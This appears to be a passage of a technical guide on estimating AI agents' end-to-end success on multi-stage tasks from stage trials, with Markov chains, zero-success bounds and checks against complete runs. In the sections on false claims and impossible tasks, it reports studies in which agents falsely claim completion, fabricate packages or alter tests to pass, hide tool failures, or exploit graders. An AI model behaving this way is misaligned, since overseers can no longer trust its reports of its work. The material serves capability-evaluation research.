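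The formula also needs a sample of runs drawn by their true status or at random. Advani instead drew 100 runs that his patterns had labelled as false claims and 100 labelled as honest failures. His 92% and 91% agreement rates are therefore the shares of each label that the human confirmed, not *Se* and *Sp*. With a sample like this, an evaluator can skip the formula and multiply the number of runs with each label by the share of them that the human judged to be false claims.

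### Fitting the steps within a trial

With a snapshot at every step, we can estimate the stage chain's transition probabilities mostly by counting. Suppose that in the 100 trials, the agents spent 1,316 steps in "working" and 105 in "reached but unnoticed". The milestone began to hold 52 times, and the agent noticed at once 26 of those times. In the other 26 cases, it noticed later 16 times, undid its success 5 times, and let the run end 5 times.

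These counts give *a* = 52/1,316 ≈ 0.040, *h* = 26/52 = 0.5, *r* = 16/105 ≈ 0.15 and *u* = 5/105 ≈ 0.05. They also reproduce the four outcomes, since 26 + 16 = 42 recognised successes. The estimate of *u* is imprecise, with an interval of about 0.02 to 0.11.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes a program called TraceToChain that automates such fitting when nobody has defined the states. It turns each step into a list of numbers, such as the type of tool and whether there was an error, and groups similar steps. It chooses the number of groups that separates the steps most clearly, treats each group as a state, and counts the moves between states. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state *i* to state *j*, $c_i$ the number of all moves out of state *i*, and *m* the number of transient states, the estimated probability is

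$$\hat Q_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}+\alpha}{c_i+\alpha(m+2)}$$

The 2 stands for the program's two endings, success and failure. The constant *α*, normally 1, adds one imaginary move to every possible destination. This is called Laplace smoothing, and it prevents a move from getting a probability of zero just because it hasn't occurred yet.

In simulated data, the program found groups such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry". These describe what the agent is doing, not whether the milestone holds, so an agent retrying a broken installation would share a state with an agent retrying a healthy one. For the stage chain, it is better to define the states from the snapshots and use only the later parts of the method.

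Smoothing matters most for rare exits. Suppose agents spend 1,316 steps working in 100 trials and never get the server running. Smoothing adds one imaginary count for each of the two transient states and four endings, which gives recognised success a probability of 1/1,322 per step. Over about 13 steps per trial, that adds up to roughly 1%. If the true rate is 1 in 400, this estimate is four times too high. It could also be too low, because 100 failures are compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

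The paper's own example shows a similar effect. One "retry" state has an estimated probability of 0.034 of exiting to success, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.092. One observed exit plus one added by smoothing would produce these figures. Smoothing can also create moves that the definitions rule out, such as a direct step from "working" to undetected success. An evaluator should fix the probabilities of those moves at zero and publish the raw counts.

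TraceToChain then tests whether the next state depends only on the current one. It uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to compare the chain with a second-order version, in which the next state also depends on the previous one. A model's AIC improves with better fit to the data and worsens with each extra parameter. With five transient states, the simple chain has 30 free probabilities and the second-order one has 150, so the second-order chain must fit much better to get the better AIC. A separate test compares the predicted and observed times to success.

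Both tests are necessary. When the team simulated 15 sets of runs from a second-order chain, the test of success times rejected none, while the AIC test rejected all 15. Each set in the main check on true first-order chains had 300 runs, so an evaluator with 100 short trials shouldn't take a pass as strong evidence. If the chain fails a test, adding the "working again" state for agents that have undone a success may fix it.

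Runs that hit the budget contribute the moves observed before the cut-off. According to the paper, this can make the exit probabilities conservative when many runs are censored. This bias should not arise if the chain fits the data and the budget was fixed in advance, because every observed step without an exit was a real opportunity to exit.

### When claims are poor evidence of belief

The method so far assumes that the agent's claims and actions show directly whether it treats the stage as complete. This usually works at the end of a trial, when the agent either moves on or doesn't, but it works less well for single steps. An agent may write "done" out of habit and then check again, or it may know that the server is up and say nothing for several steps. It is then uncertain when the agent recognised its success, so *h* and *r* are uncertain too.

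A hidden Markov model can represent this uncertainty. It has one set of probabilities for moves between true states, which nobody observes directly, and another for the label that each true state produces. *Prognosis of high‐risk human papillomavirus‐related cervical lesions*, a study from Japan, uses such a model because a pathologist can misjudge how advanced a lesion is. The true state moves between normal tissue and increasingly serious lesions, with the most serious category as an absorbing state, and the label is the pathologist's diagnosis.

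In a stage trial, the snapshots already show whether the milestone holds, so only the agent's belief is hidden. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent now treats the stage as complete. It then writes "the server is up", which it does in 80% of steps when it treats the stage as complete and in 10% when it doesn't. The probability rises to

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{0.2\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.1} \approx 0.67$$

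It makes a status query in 20% of steps when it treats the stage as complete and in 60% when it doesn't. If its next action is another status query, the probability therefore falls back to 0.40, assuming the belief hasn't changed in between. The software adjusts the transition and label probabilities to best fit the sequences observed across the whole set of trials.

Such a model can fit well and still be wrong, because frequent changes of belief and frequent labelling errors can produce similar transcripts. The Japanese study limits the possibilities by assuming that most wrong diagnoses fall in a neighbouring category. An evaluator can limit them by hand-labelling some of the trials and using those labels to set the error rates. *The versatility of multi-state models for the analysis of longitudinal data* points to a free R package for this kind of model, msm, which assumes that transition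 rates are constant, or constant within set periods.

The evaluator also has to decide when a silent agent recognised its success. *The versatility of multi-state models* discusses the same question for arthritis patients, who count as being in remission after three consecutive visits without an active joint. Remission can start at the first of these visits or at the third. Likewise, an agent that stops working on the server and spends three steps drafting a list of users may have recognised its success at the first step or the third. This choice changes *r*, but it doesn't change *d* if the agent then creates the users.

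## Setting an upper bound when a stage was never passed

When an agent fails every trial of a stage, the transcripts contain no information about the detection probability *d*, because the milestone never held. The plain product of the stage success rates is zero, although a few failures don't show that success is impossible. The evaluator can still set an upper bound, which depends on how the trials ended and how the grader would have recorded a success.

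The running example has four stages with ten trials each, all unsuccessful. Phuong and colleagues got this result in 2024 with two early Gemini models on a task called "Implement paper". The adjustments below for missed detections, shortened trials and probes are illustrations, not published results.

### What failures alone can show

If a stage has success probability *s*, the chance that *n* independent trials all fail is $(1-s)^n$. The upper limit at 97.5% confidence is the value of *s* at which this chance falls to 0.025:

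$$s = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

Ten failures in ten attempts give an upper limit of 0.31 on a stage's success probability. Multiplying four such limits gives 0.0091, or about 1 in 110, but this is needlessly high. If all four stages had a success probability of 0.31, all forty attempts would fail only about four times in ten million.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead treat the forty failures as a single result. Among all combinations of stage probabilities that give this result a chance of at least 0.025, the product is largest when the four are equal. That happens at

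$$(1-s)^{40} = 0.025 \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \approx 0.0881 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s^4 \approx 6.0\times 10^{-5}$$

The upper bound on the probability of one complete pass through the task is therefore about 1 in 16,600. A single stage could have a success probability above 0.0881. For example, it could be 0.31 if the agent had no chance at the other three stages, but then the product would be zero.

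Forty complete runs without a success would give an upper bound of 0.0881 on the end-to-end probability. The stage trials give a much lower bound, the fourth power of 0.0881, but only under the transport assumption, which would fail if a shared cause affected several stages.

Under that assumption, very small bounds need few trials. Nine failures per stage are enough for a bound of 1 in 10,000, and 29 per stage for 1 in a million. Reaching the second bound by testing complete runs instead would take about 3.7 million of them. Because so few trials can produce such a small bound, an evaluator should worry more about whether the assumption holds than about sampling error.

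The evaluator also has to fix the number of trials in advance. The rule can't certify a bound if even one trial succeeds, and switching to another rule at that point changes the error rate of the whole procedure.

Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation that assumed at the start that every value of each stage's success probability was equally likely. Their bound for this record was just below 1 in 2,700. That bound describes what someone with the same starting assumption should believe after the trials, while the joint rule limits how often the procedure gives a bound that is too low, whatever the true probabilities are.

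### Many attempts and saved progress

A bound for one pass is of little use for judging an agent that can keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same record to calculate how many attempts an agent can make before the limit on its chance of finishing exceeds 1%. An attempt is one try at one milestone. The table gives the results for four milestones at 97.5% confidence.

| Failures per milestone | Attempts allowed if each failure sends the agent back to the start | Attempts allowed if the agent keeps every milestone |
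|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

For an agent that has to start over, the limit after *B* attempts is (*B* − 3) × 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, which reaches 1% at about 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises that number to 185.

An agent that keeps its progress has about a 0.8% chance of finishing within ten attempts if its success probability is 0.0881. An eleventh attempt would raise the chance of finishing above 1%.

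Extra trials also help much less when the agent keeps its progress. Doubling the trials roughly halves the limit on each success probability. This divides the chance of four successes in a row by almost 16, so the agent can have about 14 times as many attempts. With saved progress, doubling the trials allows only about twice as many attempts. For a campaign of a million attempts and a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, roughly 1,200 failed trials are enough if the agent needs four successes in a row, but roughly 16 million are needed if it keeps its progress.

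All these figures assume that the agent doesn't improve from one attempt to the next. An agent that keeps notes on its failures may well improve.

### Checking that a success was possible

Failures count as evidence only if correct work could have succeeded and the grader would have recorded it. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined 125 command-line tasks that no agent had passed honestly. Only 78 provided evidence of a limit on the agents. In 14 of the others, the task author's own solution failed. In 8, infrastructure problems caused at least half of the failures. Agents could pass another 4 only by exploiting the grader, and the remaining 21 lacked enough evidence that any solution worked.

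In one excluded task, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work. Counting these as 18 failed trials would give an upper limit of 19%, but the attempts don't support any limit.

The team relied partly on two simple controls that a stage evaluation can copy: the author's reference solution should pass, and an empty submission should fail. The first control matters more for a zero-success bound, because a grader that wrongly accepts empty work would produce successes rather than zeros.

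However, one passing reference run is weak evidence. If the environment and grader accept correct work with probability *c*, *m* passes in a row show at 97.5% confidence only that *c* is at least $0.025^{1/m}$, which is 0.025 for one run and 0.69 for ten. Of the 78 tasks that held up, 53 had only one reference run. Even many passing runs don't show whether the grader would accept a different correct solution.

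### When the record shows only recognised successes

Some evaluations, such as the one by Højmark and colleagues, record a success only if the agent submits a correct answer. The probability of a recorded success is then *sd*, so forty failures give an upper bound of 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ on the product of the four *sd* values.

For strict unaided runs under the same conditions, no correction is needed. If someone will announce the agent's progress, or if reaching the milestone is enough to cause the harm, the evaluator needs a limit on *s* itself. If *d* is known to be 0.5 at every stage, the limit at equal probabilities doubles from 0.088 to 0.176, and the product rises by a factor of 16:

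$$s_1 s_2 s_3 s_4 \le \frac{6.0\times10^{-5}}{0.5^4} \approx 9.6\times10^{-4}$$

If nothing is known about *d*, the record sets no limit on *s*. An agent that always reached the milestone and never submitted an answer would produce the same forty failures. The best solution is to check directly whether the agent reached the milestone, which makes the division unnecessary. If the evaluator can't do that, for example because the milestone is on someone else's server, *d* has to come from a separate experiment.

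### When false claims cut the trials short

Failed trials are also weaker evidence if the agent stopped early. Suppose each trial has a budget of 100 steps, and at every stage six of the ten trials end at step 30 because the agent wrongly claims to have finished. The ten trials then cover 6 × 30 + 4 × 100 = 580 steps instead of 1,000.

If the agent will also be stopped by its own false claims in real use, the limit of 0.088 still applies. In a checked run, however, the agent would go on to use its remaining 70 steps. If its chance of reaching the milestone is a constant *a* per step, the chance of no success in all four stages is $(1-a)^{4\times580}$. Setting this to 0.025 gives *a* ≈ 0.00159, and the limit for a full 100-step stage becomes

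$$1-(1-a)^{100} \approx 0.147$$

The product rises almost eightfold, from 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁴. For this calculation, the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance when trials will stop, as long as the chance per step doesn't depend on what has happened before.

Early stops like these are common. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models long programming tasks, each split into 5 to 15 steps with a budget of two to four hours per step. Each step is a large piece of work, comparable to a stage. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the models, the median failed step used 24% to 37% of its budget. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete without naming any problem.

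*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when agents had to get software from research papers running on a new machine. The agent itself ended 102 of 181 failed runs, often after a check that was easier than the real task.

It is harder to say whether the chance of success is constant. Zeng and colleagues compared sessions by the same model on the same step and found that passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long (median ratio 1.05). Constant chances of succeeding and of stopping would produce this pattern, but so would an agent that works through a fixed plan and then stops. In the coding runs of Cim and colleagues, the first correct edit tended to come late, which fits a constant chance poorly.

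The bound depends heavily on this assumption:

| Assumption about the six shortened trials | Limit at equal probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim also ends the stage in real use | 0.088 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The chance of success is the same at every step | 0.147 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Success is impossible in the first 30 steps, so only the four full trials count | 0.206 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |

Even the last row assumes that the shortened trials would have gone no better than the full ones. If agents tend to make false claims when they are close to finishing, the true probability could be higher still. Zeng and colleagues conclude that their runs can't show whether a larger budget would help, because failing agents seldom used the one they had. Evaluators planning new trials can avoid the problem by rejecting false claims and letting the agent continue.

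### Starting with the milestone already reached

An evaluator can measure *d* for a stage the agent never passes by starting the agent with the milestone already reached, without telling it, and counting how often it moves on.

The evaluator has to divide by a lower confidence limit for *d* rather than the best estimate, because the best estimate is too high about half the time, which makes the bound too low. Over four stages, an estimate that is 10% too high lowers the result by almost a third.

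The stage trials and the probe can each produce a misleading result, so the permitted error of 2.5% must cover both. If each is allotted 1.25%, the stage trials alone give a product of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 6.0 × 10⁻⁵. The probe raises this only slightly for an agent that reliably recognises finished work. If the agent recognises the milestone in all of 20 probes at each stage, the product of the four detection probabilities is at least $0.0125^{1/20} \approx 0.80$, and the bound becomes 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

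The cost is much higher for an agent that recognises only half of its successes. The following figures assume that *d* is the same at all four stages, so the evaluator can pool the probes:

| Probes recognised | Lower limit for *d* | Bound on the product of the *s* values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.38 | 0.0053 |
| 200 of 400 | 0.44 | 0.0030 |

Dividing by the estimate of 0.5 would give 0.0019 in every row, however few probes there were. Splitting the error unevenly can lower the bound a little. With 100 probes, giving 2% to the stage trials and 0.5% to the probe lowers it from 0.0053 to 0.0041. The evaluator has to choose the split before seeing the results.

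Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, ran a large experiment of this kind. Their benchmark, FixedBench, contains 200 reports of software bugs that someone has already fixed in the code. The right response is to leave the program alone, apart from tests and documentation. Agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, and the instructions had a large effect on how often they left the code unchanged:

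| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to solve the problem | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

If these shares were detection probabilities, the choice of instruction for GPT-5.4 mini would change a four-stage bound by a factor of about 35. A probe therefore needs the same prompt as the trials whose results it will correct.

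The shares aren't quite detection probabilities, though. When told to reproduce the bug and fix it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already gone, but left the code alone in only 65.5%. When permitted to report that there was nothing to fix, it noted that the bug was gone about as often (81.0%) and left the code alone in 80.5% of runs. An agent that makes a harmless extra edit and then submits has still moved on from a finished stage, so an evaluator should count whether the agent moves on rather than whether it edited anything.

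When the agent lacked the project's change history and a working test environment, the share of correct responses to the plain bug report fell from 65.0% to 50.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Measuring *d* from a tidy prepared state may therefore overestimate its value in the original trials.

The probe can also underestimate *d* because it skips the moment when the agent reaches the milestone. That error is safe here, since dividing by a lower *d* raises the bound.

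### Starting where the milestone can't be reached

The evaluator can also make a stage impossible on purpose, for example by removing a file that the database server needs. Every claim of completion is then false, so the evaluator can measure *f* without a grader. Ordinary trials that all fail also give an estimate of *f*, but only if the grader can be trusted to recognise a success. An impossible stage also tests the grader, because any success the grader records is either an error or a sign that the stage wasn't impossible.

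More data on *f* are useful if the agent will work in checked runs without a step limit, because the correction for rejected claims, *s*/(1 − (1 − *s*)*f*), then requires an upper confidence limit for *f*. In the example, the agent made false claims in 24 of 40 trials, so the estimate of *f* is 0.6 and the upper limit is 0.75. The product is then 0.0062, ignoring the split of the permitted error. If an impossible-stage probe gave 240 false claims in 400 trials, the upper limit would fall to 0.65 and the product to 0.0022.

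In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built software projects that needed a package the agent couldn't legitimately obtain. The tests could pass only if the agent invented a replacement or altered the tests. In a setup system called SetupX, the model Qwen3.5 Plus did this in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with such a rule in the prompt. SetupX still marked most fabricated setups as successful, so its success reports would have been useless for grading.

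In a simpler system with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem, two models fabricated nothing in 16 runs. The 97.5% upper confidence bound on the fabrication rate is still 21%. The comparison changes the software as well as the instructions, but it shows how much a measured *f* can depend on whether the agent has an acceptable way to report failure.

Making a task impossible is hard. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, created 1,036 such tasks by removing tools that every successful run had used. Two human annotators checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. Models still correctly answered hundreds of the tasks. In 91 of 100 such cases the team examined, the model had answered without using any tool, perhaps because it remembered the answer from its training data. An evaluator who counted these correct answers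 as false claims would overestimate *f*.

The nine models wrongly judged that they could go ahead with 23.5% to 73.9% of the impossible tasks. These figures aren't values of *f* either, because an agent that starts an impossible task may still admit failure later. When one model planned the work and another carried it out, the best pair went ahead with 2.6% of these tasks.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer match for *f*, from tests that gave agents broken tools and missing files. When no tool could open the file the question was about, the share of runs in which the agent didn't report the failure ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. These are older models, but a spread this wide is a reason to measure *f* for each agent.

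A rate measured on impossible tasks may not apply to a stage that is possible but very hard. A missing file produces an error message that the agent can report, while a subtle mistake in its own work may produce none. An obviously blocked task could therefore give too low a value, and the pattern Advani found across easy and hard tasks also suggests this. Smyth and colleagues measured high rates on feasible reviews, without broken tools or missing inputs. The evaluator should compare the probe with the failed ordinary trials and, if the two disagree, use the higher upper limit for *f*.

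## Checking the model against complete runs

If the agent never passes a stage, an evaluator has nothing to compare a prediction with. Testing the formulas for *s*, *d* and *f* therefore requires a task that the agent completes often enough for the evaluator to count completions. An easier version of the dangerous task could work, or two consecutive stages of it.

### Predicting the rate, then counting it

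The following procedure is a construction, not a published protocol.

1. Run the stage trials and record all four outcomes.
2. Write down the predicted end-to-end rates for unaided, checked and announced runs.
3. Run the whole task many times in each of the three ways, with the same prompt, environment and budget.
4. Compare the end-to-end rates, and also the number of runs that pass each stage.

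The table shows the predictions for two copies of the server stage without a step limit. A complete run counts only if the agent recognises both successes.

| Kind of run | Plain product of *s* | Extended model | 95% margin with 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.224 | 0.177 | ±0.075 |
| Checked | 0.224 | 0.327 | ±0.092 |
| Announced | 0.224 | 0.444 | ±0.097 |

Unaided runs alone are a weak test because an evaluator needs about 600 of them for an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.177 from 0.224, even with perfectly accurate stage rates. Switching announcements on and off is a much more efficient way to find out whether recognition matters, since distinguishing the unaided rate from the announced one takes only about 50 runs of each kind.

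The evaluator also has to set the chances of repair (*g*), of a harmless gap (*k*) and of moving on after an undetected success (*m*) before seeing the complete runs. Otherwise the evaluator could choose values that fit almost any result. If 23.5% of the unaided runs succeeded, *g* = 0.5 would fit, but so would *k* = 0.24 with no repairs. The evaluator can use the transcripts to distinguish these two explanations, because an agent that repairs a mistake goes back to the earlier stage. A chain that passes the fit tests in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* still needs to be checked against complete runs, since those tests don't cover the joins between stages.

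### Ten tasks measured both ways

In 2024, Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method against complete runs on ten tasks in which each part depends on the one before. Several tasks were adapted from GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four. Both models are now old, but the experiment is mainly a test of the method.

The team made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 trials of each milestone. An agent had 30 messages for the whole task, so each trial of a later milestone continued a successful trial of an earlier one with only the messages that remained. A trial ended when the agent submitted an answer for its milestone.

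The team then graded the complete runs twice. Strict grading required a correct submission for every milestone, in order, while the other grading depended only on the final answer. All rates below are percentages.

| Task | Milestones | Complete runs, strict | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Complete runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 2 | 1 | 0.1 (0.3) | 3 |
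| Debug a program | 2 | 30 | 36.4 (45.2) | 40 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 20 | 17.6 (23.2) | 25 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72 | 66.6 (75.3) | 76 |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 38 | 31.7 (39.8) | 48 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 46 | 39.2 (47.7) | 79 |
| Food sales | 2 | 73 | 76.9 (84.4) | 95 |
| Fibonacci numbers | 3 | 27 | 24.8 (32.8) | 29 |
| Freon volume | 2 | 58 | 55.6 (64.9) | 91 |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 96 | 95.2 (96.6) | 96 |

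Under strict grading, the success rate in complete runs fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside for seven, always above the upper limit. For those seven tasks, the limit was too low to serve as an upper bound on the rate of correct answers.

The exception under strict grading was the task of modifying a small program, running it, and modifying it again. Only 7 of the 100 first-stage trials passed, and all seven solutions looked poor. The estimated success rate for the whole task was 0.1% when the second stage started from these solutions and 4.3% when it started from a human-written one. The measured rate was 1%. Dividing both estimates by the first stage's 7% pass rate gives second-stage pass rates of about 1% from the first-stage solutions and 60% from the human-written start.

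All 100 second-stage trials came from the same seven starts, so they gave much less information than 100 independent trials, and the interval didn't account for this. This problem is more specific than the one the team gives, which is that weak first-stage solutions spoiled the second stage. Complete runs also have to build on the agent's own weak solutions, which should lower the true rate too.

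The observed rate of 1% is also based on just one success in 100 runs. If the true rate were 0.3%, the upper limit of the estimate, 100 runs would still produce at least one success 26% of the time. If it were 4.3%, they would produce at most one success about 7% of the time. The result is a good reason to collect more than seven starts, but it doesn't show which kind of start gave the more accurate estimate.

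### Errors that *d* and *f* can repair

Under strict grading, the measured stage rates already included recognition, so multiplying them by *d* would have spoiled predictions that were mostly good.

The final-answer results are harder to repair. Across the ten tasks, 582 complete runs ended with a correct final answer, and 121 of these failed the strict grading. Two tasks, the scavenger hunt and the freon problem, account for 66 of the 121. The extended model can represent some of the ways in which this happens:

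- If the agent had the right intermediate answer but didn't submit it properly, the trial understated *s*. In the freon task, 58 of the 91 runs with a correct final answer also passed the strict grading. If missing submissions explained the whole gap, *d* would be 0.64 for the first milestone, and the corrected estimate would be 0.556/0.64 ≈ 0.87, close to the true 0.91.
- If the agent submitted a wrong answer and corrected it later, the trial recorded a failure where the complete run had a mistaken completion followed by a repair. Predicting this takes *f* and *g*.
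- If the agent guessed its way past a missed milestone, the gap was harmless. One milestone had 12 possible answers, so *k* would be about 1/12.

No value of *d* or *f* can account for a run that takes a different route or reaches the milestones in a different order. In one maths problem, the milestones assumed a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model solving it worked in marathons per hour and never needed the listed value. An evaluator can choose broader milestones that every route must pass, or model each route as its own chain and add the probabilities, provided that no run counts twice. Someone would have to read the 121 transcripts to find out how much of the gap each cause explains.

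Isolated tests can also miss recovery within a stage. *Imaging-101* (2026) tested coding agents on scientific imaging problems, checking each agent's plan, its separate program modules and the finished solution. Claude-4.6-Opus completed 5 of the 7 tasks where its plan and modules had both passed. It also completed 3 of the 22 where both had failed, by reflecting on and correcting its work. A model that multiplied the stage probabilities and set each failed test to zero would predict no completions among those 22 tasks.

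### Twenty subtasks in a row

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with 19 recent models and much longer chains. Each task starts with a failing call to a web service, such as one with an expired password token, and the agent must finish the job. The same subtasks appear both separately and in chains of up to 20. For each model and each simulated environment, the team multiplied the success rates on the separate subtasks and compared the product with the success rate on the chain.

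For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and observed completion rates agreed (84.3% and 84.4%), although large errors in individual environments cancelled out. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%. This comparison excludes two environments in which no model ever completed the longest chain, which raises the observed rate, but even with them included it is 60.9%.

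Wan and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that not all the listed milestones are necessary, because the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier results that matter for it. Successful runs of 20 subtasks in the remaining environments used a median of 14 tool calls, which suggests that agents skipped many of the subtasks. The second cause is that a model that can handle the early parts of an environment tends to handle the later parts too. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

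The choice of final milestone affected the result nearly as much as the multiplication did. In 169 of the 219 failed runs behind the 74.4% success rate, the agent left every checked part of the system in the correct state but gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Grading only the system's state would have raised the success rate to 94%. Nearly all 169 runs came from two environments, so using the same allowance for wrong or incomplete answers in every environment would be inaccurate for almost all of them.

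### Shared causes

The tendency for successes to go together can ruin a product even when every stage rate is right on average. Suppose a task has five stages and two equally common variants. In the easy variant the agent gets through each stage with probability 0.8, and in the hard one with probability 0.1. Trials that mix the variants give an average of 0.45 per stage, so the predicted and true end-to-end rates are

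$$0.45^5 \approx 0.018 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.8^5+0.1^5}{2} \approx 0.164$$

The prediction is too low by a factor of nine. Adding *d* and *f* to the model doesn't help, because 0.8 and 0.1 could already be values of *sd*. Multiplying within each variant and then averaging corrects the error. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make the same point about repeated attempts at a task, where raising the average success rate to a power generally gives a different result from raising each rate to that power and then averaging.

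Dependence between stages can also make the product too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which perfectly calibrated confidences in each step multiply to 1/4, but the true probability of completing the task is either 1/2 or 0. This happens when two steps each succeed half the time and either always succeed together, which gives 1/2, or never do, which gives 0. Stages that share a time budget could come close to the second case if a slow success in one leaves no time for the next.

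The model that either completes every stage or refuses throughout is an extreme case. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a general version, in which one hidden variable determines the outcome of every attempt in a run. With probability *r* they all succeed, and otherwise they all fail. Multiplying the success rates from separate trials of two milestones then gives *r*², but the true rate of completing both in one run is *r*. With *r* = 0.1 and five stages, the prediction would be 0.00001 instead of 0.1.

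The transport assumption has to hold after every possible history, not just on average. If stages can depend on each other in any way, testing them separately has no advantage over testing the whole task.

An evaluator can find shared causes that stay fixed for a variant by repeating trials on that variant. In the two-variant example, two trials of one stage on the same variant would both succeed 32.5% of the time, compared with about 20% for independent trials with the same average success rate of 0.45. Shared causes that change from run to run, like the hidden variable, show up only within complete runs.

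Differences between tasks can also look like a change in the agent during a run. In complete runs of the two-variant example, the agent passes the first stage 45% of the time, the second 72% and the third 79%, counting only runs that reached each stage. The pass rate rises only because runs of the hard variant tend to fail early.

Researchers have run into this problem when studying how success depends on task length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of equivalent human work, as in a chain of equal stages. Later analyses concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates produces the same curves those analyses relied on, so the curves can't support their conclusion.

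Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. Zhao cites an analysis of data from the evaluator METR in which 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Zhao's own analysis shows no sign that the failure rate falls over the course of a task. The rate seems to rise for the five strongest models in an early METR data set, though this result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that an agent that gets through the early stages is less likely to fail at later ones.

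Variation between tasks also makes the comparison with complete runs less precise than the number of runs suggests. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The standard error of the average success rate was 0.073, but treating all 400 runs as separate tasks would have given 0.025. Wan and colleagues allowed for this variation in their intervals. GPT-5.5 completed 72.7% of its 55 runs of 20 subtasks each, but these came from only eleven environments, so the 90% interval is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%.

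### With announcements and without

Comparing complete runs with and without announcements of stage completion shows whether recognition limits an agent's performance. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) describes Orchestra, a robot system in which a learned judge decides when to move from one subtask to the next. Replacing this judge with the simulator's exact completion signal raised the average number of completed steps only from 7.350 to 7.374. In a task that involved picking up objects, the robot completed just 2.2 of 10 steps even with the exact signal, because most of the difficulty lay in the movements.

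For this system, a model without *d* and *f* would have predicted the effect of announcements almost perfectly. But this result depends on the judge's quality. A simpler classifier in the same paper switched to the next subtask at the right time in only 55% of cases.

*Incident-Arena* (2026) describes the opposite situation. Its agents have an hour to repair a faulty computer system, and they take their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. Many then fail by misjudging whether they have finished. Some declare the incident over while the system is still recovering, for example while a queue of delayed work is draining. A checker could catch these mistaken completions and send the agents back to work.

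In another 329 failures, agents undid their own success, most often by moving a maintenance window to another unsafe time. A checker that only rejects false claims would do little to prevent these failures, but telling the agents as soon as they succeeded might have stopped them. Waiting longer before declaring success isn't a solution, since on eleven of the twelve tasks with enough data, agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action did better than those that waited at least five.

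Rescoring old runs takes less work than making new ones, but it measures only the effect of correcting the agent's report. *Done, But Not Sure* kept the final state of each simulated house and replaced the agent's report with the correct one, which by definition raises benchmark success from *sd* to *s*. In the server stage, this would raise the rate from 0.421 to 0.474. Real runs with announcements reach 0.667 because announcements also change what the agent does next, so rescoring would capture only about a fifth of the gain.

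### When counting recognised successes is enough

The evaluator can simply count recognised successes if the stage trials and the real runs have the same source of recognition, prompt and budget, and the agent rarely repairs its mistakes. That count is not enough for applying results from one kind of run to another.

| Stage trials | Runs to predict | What to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Unaided | Recognised successes |
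| Announced | Announced | Successes |
| Graded only on the state of the world | Unaided | *s* and *d* |
| Unaided | Checked, no step limit | *s*, *d* and *f* |
| Unaided | Announced, or with a different step limit | The per-step probabilities of the stage chain |

Recognition plays no part when software gives the agent one step at a time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) does this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. The correct move at each step follows from a fixed strategy, so the researchers could measure a model's error rate on a random sample of steps and use it to predict the success rate and cost of the whole run. The error rate hardly changed as they added disks. Their complete run succeeded, which fits the prediction, but one success isn't enough to show that the predicted rate was accurate.

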